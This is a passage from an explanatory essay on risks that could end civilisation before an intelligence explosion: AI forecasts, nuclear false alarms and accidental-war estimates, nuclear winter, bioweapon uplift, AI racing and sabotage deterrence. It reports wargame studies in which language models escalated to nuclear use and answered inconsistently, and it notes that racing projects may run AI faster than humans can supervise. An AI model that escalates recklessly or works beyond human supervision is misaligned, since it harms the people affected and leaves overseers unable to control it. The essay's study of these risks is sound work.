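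In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel about a different milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave an 80% chance that this would happen by the end of the century. If it does, their median date is 2047, and the AI experts' is 2050. These dates do not directly contradict the forecast for 2027, because an automated AI researcher could exist long before AI masters every office job. But the AI Futures Project also gives roughly even odds that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That is harder than the institute's milestone, so the two groups disagree by about twenty years. The panel answered before METR's assessment, which may account for part of the gap.

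Earlier forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Good's twentieth-century deadline passed, and Vinge's range runs until 2030. In a 2023 survey described in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave even odds that AI could download and fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028. In Epoch AI's test, agents were already running their own training experiments two years before that date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised the figure to 75%. By November the AI Futures Project thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

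The project has also revised its dates often. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one author's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and were somewhat more confident in them. They made the much larger change less than three months later.

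Treating each forecast's milestone as a stand-in for the threshold gives a rough value for *a*, the yearly chance of reaching that threshold. The last column uses the illustrative background risk of 0.2% a year.

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance and date | Implied a | Chance of failing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces a company's human researchers | At least 50% by the end of 2027 | 45% or more | 0.4% or less |
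| Ord | AI could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science | 50% by 2038 | About 6% | About 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 40% by 2047 | About 2.4% | About 8% |

The first row is the most likely to understate the risk that civilisation fails first. A company could replace all its researchers with AI in 2027 and find that r is below 1, or that it has too few chips to run its AI's experiments. The threshold might then still be decades away.

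## How nuclear war could begin by accident or misjudgement

If the threshold is decades away, civilisation has to get through those decades without a catastrophic nuclear war. Such a war could start even if no government wanted one. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how likely it is that the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack.

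### From a warning to a launch order

An American warning begins when a satellite detects the heat of a rocket or a radar detects a missile in flight. Staff at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for attacks, then hold a Missile Display Conference to work out what the sensor detected. They held between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983. If a different kind of sensor confirms the launch, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference, which happened at most twice a year in that period. If more radars confirm it, NORAD calls a Missile Attack Conference, where the president decides whether to fire. No American alarm is publicly known to have led to a Missile Attack Conference.

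The president would have to decide before incoming warheads could destroy the missiles or cut off the order to launch them. The table shows how many minutes Barrett and colleagues assume each country's leaders would have, with the most likely value in brackets.

| Apparent attack | US, calm period | US, crisis | Russia, calm period | Russia, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles from the other country's territory | 8–22½ (15) | 15–25½ (20) | 2–20 (11) | 9–23 (16) |
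| Missiles from a nearby submarine | 0–2½ (0) | 0–5½ (3) | 0–1 (0) | 0–1 (0) |

Leaders have more time in a crisis mostly because the model assumes they would act on less evidence. They would respond to a warning from either satellites or radar, a policy known as launch on warning, instead of waiting for both as they do in calm periods.

A crisis also makes mistakes more likely. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about how likely an attack was, and any two of these justified high confidence that an attack was under way. Political tension could therefore supply half the confirmation before any sensor had detected anything. NORAD also feared sabotage, so in a crisis it would have treated a sensor's unexplained failure as a sign of attack.

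*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes an extra step in the Soviet launch procedure. In peacetime, the missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order. After a serious alarm, the General Staff would arrange a conference call between the country's political and military leaders, who could use terminals in their "nuclear suitcases" to send a preliminary command that made a launch possible but did not order one. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, which a false alarm would not produce, before the leaders ordered a launch.

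Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed and that Russia may have published the option to make attackers less certain of its response.

### False warnings in 1979, 1983 and 1995

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a telephone call reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, gave this account after hearing it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces it alongside declassified documents.

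NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, though the president was not on board. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Staff caught the mistake quickly because satellites and radars also sent their data directly to other command centres, as the defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained to Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). They noticed inconsistencies within a minute, and a Threat Assessment Conference dismissed the apparent attack in less than six.

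The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but his memo is from the same month and also admits several errors. Bomber crews did start their engines during another false alarm in June 1980, which officials blamed on a faulty 46-cent chip.

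The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that the safeguards were as good as Brown believed. If a real Soviet missile test had coincided with the false display, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officials might have reacted much more strongly.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system that had entered service nine months earlier reported several American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, found no fault in the equipment, but he could see no missiles in the satellite's images. He also thought the United States was unlikely to attack without warning, and would use many more missiles if it did. He reported the alert as a false alarm. Investigators later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

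Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks they exaggerate the danger. The alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, as others did fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anybody there considered acting on it. Even if they had, they would at most have sent the preliminary command. But the Soviet leadership took the incident seriously enough to set up a high-level investigation, and Podvig's account depends on officers following procedure in an unusually tense year.

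Other Soviet false alarms support his view that officers distrusted their equipment. In 1978, a commander demonstrating a radar station to a visiting official ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre received a warning of a Chinese attack, and an army command centre cancelled the warning seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

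On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had probably not reached the radar's operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear suitcase to consult military leaders. Russia Matters quotes an American expert who wrote in 2013 that a global nuclear war "almost started by mistake".

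Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the suitcase that day. No well-informed person without a stake in the story has confirmed that he did, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the device to him a day later. No account suggests that anyone sent the preliminary command.

### Misreading the other side in 1962 and 1983

The most dangerous of these incidents may have involved no warning system. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On the night of 27 October 1962, one of them, B-59, had to surface because its batteries were flat. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and fired over 300 shells near it.

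The captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently thought that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

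The evidence for this is weaker than the story's fame suggests. The people who reported Savitsky's order did not witness his exchange with Arkhipov (National Security Archive, 2022). In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov left out his own role and described the emergency dive as something that could have happened. He was trying to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence is only weak evidence against the story. Nobody knows whether destroying American warships would have led to a full nuclear war, but the leaders deciding how to respond would already have been close to one.

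In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Since 1981 the main task of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, had been to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. During the exercise, the KGB wrongly told its foreign stations that American forces had gone on alert. Soviet aircraft in Eastern Europe prepared to use nuclear weapons. American commanders noticed some of this activity but chose not to raise their own alert level, and the exercise ended on schedule.

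Historians disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. A US presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that their fear was genuine and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". Sceptics such as the historian Simon Miles point out that the exercise does not appear in the known records of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main committee, and that several senior officials later denied knowing of any plan to strike first. Some of the records are still secret. The National Security Archive (2018) published documents showing that some senior Soviet figures feared a Western attack in 1983, to varying degrees. The evidence for a planned Soviet strike is weak, but a nervous commander or an accident could have made the alert much more dangerous.

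Chatham House, a British policy institute, concludes from incidents like these that the world has been lucky, because individuals sometimes prevented disaster by not following the rules. That explanation fits B-59 better than the American false alarm of 1979, when the cross-checks worked as intended.

### How to estimate the yearly chance of an accidental war

Barrett and colleagues estimate how often serious false alarms occur and the chance that one leads to a launch. For a calm period, a simplified version of their calculation is

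yearly risk = serious alarms a year × chance that one reaches a leader × chance that the leader launches.

The published American figures average about 0.86 serious alarms a year. If the Russian rate is the same, the two countries together have about 1.7 a year, or 63 over the 37 years that the model covers. For something that has not happened in n opportunities, the model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the record. The average estimate is then

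1/(n + 2).

If none of the 63 alarms reached a leader, the estimated chance that the next one does is 1/65. In the model, the 1995 rocket counts separately, as the one occasion on which a leader considered launching and decided against it, which gives an average chance of 1/3 that a leader launches. The annual chance of a launch is then 1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3, or about 0.9%.

The full model also includes crises and nuclear terrorism, and runs 10,000 times with different inputs. Its median estimate of the risk is 0.9% a year, the mean is 2%, and the 90% range is 0.02% to 7%.

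The number of alarms has little effect on the simplified calculation. Half as many alarms would lower the yearly chance of one reaching a leader only from 2.6% to 2.5%, because a shorter record of harmless alarms is weaker evidence that the next one will be harmless.

The chance that a leader launches matters far more, and it is close to a guess. If Podvig is right that Yeltsin never considered launching, n is zero, the average chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the yearly risk rises to 1.3%. Oddly, the estimated risk goes up if a famous close call was less dangerous than thought. This is because there is almost no evidence about leaders, so the result depends on the model's starting assumption. If a leader would launch only once in a thousand such alarms, the yearly risk would be about 0.003%.

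Other evidence doesn't narrow this down much. NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, and governments may be deliberately vague about when they would launch. Thirty-seven years without an accidental war only rule out a yearly risk above about 8%, at 95% confidence, and this figure doesn't correct for survivorship bias, since only people who survived could make the calculation. The model also assumes that Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Russian leaders would wait for nuclear explosions before launching, most of the risk from Russian false alarms disappears.

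Crises account for about half of the estimated risk, although the model assumes that they take up only about 14 hours a year on average. It expects a crisis on the scale of Cuba roughly once in forty years, lasting about three weeks. Each country would typically have about eight minor alarms in that time, and an unexplained one could be enough to bring in the president. If staff take 3½ minutes on average to explain an alarm, the chance that it is still unexplained after t minutes is

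e^(−t/3.5).

That is 0.3% after 20 minutes but about 40% after 3¼ minutes, the most likely decision time for an American president facing an apparent submarine attack in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. If each believed the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

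New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), President Donald Trump did not accept a Russian offer to keep to the limits for another year. His administration wanted talks that also included China.

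In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This statement of intent does not limit any weapons.

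The United States and Russia both seem ready to deploy more nuclear weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads worldwide at the start of 2025, roughly 2,100 of them on missiles at high alert.

The accidental-war calculation does not include the number of warheads, so the treaty's expiry affects the damage a war could do more directly than the chance of a false alarm. The expiry could still make accidents more likely if each side knows less about the other's forces and assumes the worst. Contact between the two militaries could help, and The Moscow Times (2026) reports that within hours of the expiry they agreed to restore a high-level dialogue suspended in 2021.

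Wars involving nuclear powers may matter more because they can turn into crises. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and India and Pakistan attacked each other's territory for four days in May 2025. Barrett and colleagues, writing before either conflict, thought their estimate of the chance of a US–Russian crisis was probably too high, which is harder to believe now. If leaders would dismiss any false alarm in a calm period, doubling the number of crises would roughly double the risk of accidental war.

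### Whether a nuclear war would prevent an intelligence explosion

A nuclear war would kill many people directly, but the larger danger to civilisation may be famine. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years and cool the surface, an effect known as nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the effect on food supplies in *Nature Food* in 2022, assuming that countries would stop trading food.

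In the smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, which kill 27 million people directly and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. About 255 million people have no food by the end of the second year. In a war between the United States and Russia, the soot reaches 150 million tonnes, world calorie production falls by about 90%, and more than five billion people have no food. Australia is one of the few countries that could still feed itself, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's early guess that it would survive.

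Researchers disagree about the amount of soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on the climate was small. Critics replied that the simulated area, based on a suburb of Atlanta, had much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. The simulation also does not show what thousands of larger weapons would do. But if a US–Russian war sent up only a thirtieth of the soot that Xia and colleagues assume, its effect on the climate would be similar to that of their smallest scenario.

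*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a 2025 review by the US National Academies, did not settle the dispute. It found important gaps in knowledge from the fires through to the food supply, and called for more research. Five billion deaths are therefore a serious possibility, but the estimate depends on a chain of uncertain assumptions.

A nuclear war in South Asia that produced little soot would probably only delay an intelligence explosion, because most AI laboratories and advanced chip factories would survive. A US–Russian war could stop AI development for much longer, even without a nuclear winter. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the factories there depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands is in NATO, so the war could destroy ASML even if no weapon fell on Taiwan. Rebuilding the industry would also require skills that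 engineers mostly learn on the job.

Surviving chips could keep running for some years if they had electricity. If AI could already do all of its own research, a stored copy might replace many of the lost researchers, and a software-only intelligence explosion might still be possible. If AI still needed human researchers, survivors short of food would have little reason to support those researchers.

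Even five billion deaths would leave up to three billion people alive, and their descendants might rebuild. If one accidental war in ten made rebuilding impossible, a 0.9% yearly chance of such a war would add about 0.09% a year to background risk, a little under half of the illustrative 0.2%.

Even if a nuclear war only delayed the intelligence explosion by fifty years, a background risk of 0.2% a year would add about a 10% chance that civilisation fails first.

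## How the approach to an intelligence explosion could itself bring disaster

A background risk of 0.2% a year may be much too low for the last few years before an intelligence explosion. AI that speeds up research could also help people make weapons, and a government that expects a rival to build superintelligence first might attack while it still can. If these dangers raised the risk to 1% a year for five years, the chance that civilisation fails in that time would be about 5% instead of 1%.

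### When more people can do great harm

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one. No government could have kept such a simple discovery secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Sooner or later a few people would have destroyed cities for money, for revenge, or just to see what happened.

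Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade, which is a much lower threshold than civilisational failure. Part of the danger comes from what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

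Bill Joy feared that more and more individuals would be able to launch such an attack, but the share of them who would try matters too:

expected attacks a year = people able to carry one out × share of them who would try that year.

AI could raise both the number of people able to start a deadly pandemic and the average chance that each of them tries. Suppose that 10,000 specialists have the ability, and that each has a one-in-100-million chance of trying in a given year. The world should then expect one attack every 10,000 years. Suppose AI then gives the same ability to a million people. Specialists have trained for years and have careers to lose, so the wider group may well include a larger share of would-be attackers. If the chance per person rises to one in 10 million, the world should expect an attack every ten years, which is a thousand times as often, even though only a hundred times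 as many people have the ability.

Most attacks would probably fail, or fall far short of ending civilisation. If one in fifty ended it permanently, attacks would add 0.2% a year to background risk, doubling the illustrative figure. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten attacks would cut the addition to 0.02%.

AI might also replace accomplices. In a scenario Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people working for a year can make a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release. He thinks that if this were possible, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. But a plotter who has to recruit four others risks being reported by each of them. If every recruit has a 20% chance of alerting the police, only 41% of such plots stay secret. Someone who could get the missing skills from an AI would not have to take that risk.

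### Engineered pandemics and mirror life

Pathogens are the most worrying weapons of this kind because they spread by themselves. They also escape by accident. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to those from about 1950 spread around the world. A virus circulating naturally would have changed much more in that time, so many researchers suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the disease killed a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham. Anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 2004 researchers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS, and the mother of one of them died.

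None of these accidents came close to ending civilisation, but they didn't involve pathogens designed to kill as many people as possible. The risk of an accident grows with the number of laboratories that do dangerous work, regardless of anyone's motives, and AI could increase that number by making the work cheaper.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could spread through ecosystems with very little to stop it. The scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, recommended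 that nobody do so without compelling evidence that the cells would be safe. They thought creating one would take at least another decade.

Bostrom has a category for inventions with a hidden danger, whose makers go ahead because they believe the benefits outweigh the risks. Mirror life might have been one of these. Encouragingly, scientists noticed the problem years before anyone could create a mirror cell. But if AI fits a decade of progress in biology into two years, they will have much less time to notice the next hidden danger.

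### Whether AI helps novices

AI models have become very good at answering questions about laboratory work. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published a test of practical virology problems. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44% of the answers right, while expert virologists got 22% on questions matched to their specialities. The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

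Doing laboratory work is harder than answering questions about it. In a study published in February 2026, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the others, but the AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. A combined estimate put the AI group's chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

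Another study from the same month gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The two results are compatible if novices mainly lack manual skill and experience. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, also tried to use biological weapons. It had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but nobody is known to have fallen ill from the biological attacks.

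The laboratory result is less reassuring now than when Active Site collected the data, because current models are much more capable than those of mid-2025. Novices may also be the wrong people to test, because somebody with several years of training may lack only one or two skills, which AI might supply.

Several safeguards do not depend on settling this. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting everybody buy a machine that makes it. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and use other programs to screen conversations. These protections are much weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can retrain such models to comply.

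### Racing for a decisive lead

Governments already have weapons that could devastate civilisation, so the danger they pose depends mostly on their incentives. During the Cold War, missile submarines made a surprise attack much less attractive, because enough of them would survive to strike back. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, which would restore the advantage of firing first. Gubrud had feared that nanotechnology would also give an advantage to whoever fired first.

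In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong compared a race to start an intelligence explosion with the race to build the atomic bomb. They thought slightly better drones would matter little, since a country that was somewhat behind could still rely on its nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion, however, could speed up research itself. If it made military research twenty times as fast, a country with a six-month lead could make ten years of ordinary progress in that time, which might be enough to disarm a nuclear power safely. Leads at least that long are quite normal. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, despite having spies inside the American project.

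Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong also expected competitors to take more risks with the AI itself. A project can go faster by running more copies of its AI at higher speed, but people then can't supervise the work in detail. An accident would threaten everyone, while the winner would get most of the benefit. The project most willing to gamble, or most optimistic about the risks, is therefore likely to take the lead. These dangers add to transition risk rather than background risk.

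Bostrom describes how hard it could be to resist this pressure. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to be sure, they would have wanted to wait. But they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

A treaty would give all the competitors more time. Shulman and Armstrong thought controlling AI would benefit states more than controlling nuclear weapons had, but would be harder. AI is useful for almost everything, and checking for secret projects would require very intrusive monitoring of researchers and computers. A country that broke the treaty by secretly starting an intelligence explosion could also become strong enough to ignore any sanctions.

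The main worry about civilisation failing before an intelligence explosion is that the side falling behind in AI might start a war. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent within months has a reason to fight before then, even if the war would be terrible.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed using this fear to discourage a race, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to build superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if everything else fails. Since each state expects this, none should try to get far ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like this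 may happen even if nobody plans it, but that it will be stable only if each side can monitor and sabotage the other's work.

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens a state that has already attacked, while MAIM threatens one that is doing research. Somebody therefore has to decide when the research has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the clearest line would be fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation.

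That line may be very hard to see from outside. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that outsiders can see chips and data centres but not a better algorithm. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had been cheap to train. If a country bought a large number of chips to build a national cloud computing service, a rival might also mistake the purchase for a dash to superintelligence.

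Suppose that a real dash is under way in one month out of every hundred, and that an intelligence agency detects 90% of real dashes but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months. Out of 10,000 months, it would correctly raise the alarm in 90 and wrongly raise it in 495, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real.

The agency might well do worse than this. METR found much of the evidence from inside Anthropic ambiguous, and a foreign government would usually have less evidence.

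The RAND researcher Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are mostly describing the dangers of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would spy on one another and consider sabotage even if nobody had written about MAIM, so it is better to agree on warnings, inspections and a series of limited steps. They think an intelligence explosion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also say that large data centres are hard to hide underground because they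 use so much power and give off so much heat.

Abandoning the proposal would not remove the temptation to attack, and agreed inspections would probably help under any policy. The case for the threat itself is weaker, because a government that has publicly promised to stop a rival may feel obliged to act on an alarm it would otherwise have checked first.

Mazarr would prefer the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side wins. Protected and widely dispersed computers would also make an attack less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend resilience for similar reasons. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became almost impossible to hack but remained vulnerable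 to missiles, a state determined to stop one would have only the most dangerous option left.

Sabotage would make civilisation more likely to fail before reaching the threshold, because it would delay the threshold and the attacks might escalate. Suppose sabotage cuts the yearly chance of reaching the threshold from 10% to 5%. If it also brings a 5% yearly chance of an armed strike, and one strike in ten leads to nuclear war, the yearly chance of such a war is 0.5%. If civilisation never recovers from one in ten of these wars, the yearly background risk rises from 0.2% to 0.25%. The chance of failing first then rises from 2% to almost 5%, mostly because of the delay. The extra time might still be worth having if it made the transition much safer.

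### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders who face such a decision may ask an AI for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides stated an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one.

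In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 had picked a lower level of escalation before an accident raised it.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A government that expects a rival to start an intelligence explosion by a certain date is in an uncomfortably similar position to a player facing a deadline. Kenneth Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of other differences between the games.

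In a much larger test, reported in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of actions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of cases.

The number of decisions explains some of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both players made a choice each turn. If each of those roughly 31 choices had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include one. The actual share was twice that, probably because Payne's models had an opponent to beat and information showing when they were losing.

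Jensen and colleagues also found the models inconsistent. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the model might answer very differently the next time.

These experiments are weak evidence of how often human leaders would start a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the experiments produce data about language models, not people. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and shows of resolve. To deter attacks, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data. Payne suggests that models may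 also lack the fear that restrained leaders during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

The results are more relevant to leaders who rely on a model's advice. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still draw up the options or summarise the intelligence. An earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nobody can verify that an advanced model will not recommend a catastrophic escalation. Nobody has measured how far such advice would change a real leader's decision, so there is no good way to turn these results into a yearly risk.

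### AI as protection

AI could also make the years before the threshold safer. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be to help people think differently about escalation and risk. AI might also help staff explain false alarms faster. If it halved the average time this takes, from 3½ minutes to 1¾, the chance that an alarm was still unexplained after 3¼ minutes would fall from about 40% to 16%.

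Better intelligence would also make mistaken attacks on AI projects less likely. In the example above, only 15% of the agency's alarms were real. If AI cut the false alarms from 5% of months to 0.5%, that share would rise to 65%. About a third of alarms would still be false, and better forecasts help only if leaders believe them.

AI might also make treaties easier to check. Hendrycks and Khoja propose AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify chip locations. Arnold objects that some of these tools do not exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the point they were meant to guard. Shulman and Armstrong thought the first countries with a decisive lead in AI might use that lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Progress could then be slower, but other countries would first have to get through the dangerous period in which somebody gains the lead.

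Early detection is probably more valuable against pandemics than faster vaccine design. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks sooner will have infected about 25 times fewer people. AI could help by spotting unfamiliar genetic sequences in samples from hospitals or sewage. Vaccine design is already quick. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took up most of that time, and AI cannot speed them up nearly as much as design.

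The order in which these abilities arrive therefore matters. An AI that helps somebody design a pathogen could become available with a single software release, while a network of detectors or a stock of good masks takes years to build. Governments can start on both defences now, and neither depends on identifying the pathogen in advance.

They could also restrict the most dangerous research. Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. A narrow ban would sacrifice much less. For example, a ban on creating mirror bacteria would still let chemists make mirror-image molecules for medicines.

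## Stagnation, collapse and the chance of a second attempt

Civilisation could also fail without a war or a plague. Russell Wallace opens his 2009 essay *Why safety is not safe* with a librarian in the year 3009, who travels by horse and cart and wonders what became of the people who once flew to the Moon. He finds no sign of a catastrophe. Progress had stopped, and humanity eventually dies out as the Sun grows hotter.

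### The end of Zheng He's fleets

Wallace's main historical example is China. Between 1405 and 1433, Admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions, some of which reached East Africa, in ships that were arguably better than any in Europe. The fleets were gone by the 16th century. The immediate cause was political, and Wallace notes that scholars still disagree about the underlying causes. China had already survived wars, plagues and famines, so he concludes that something much less visible did more damage than all of them.

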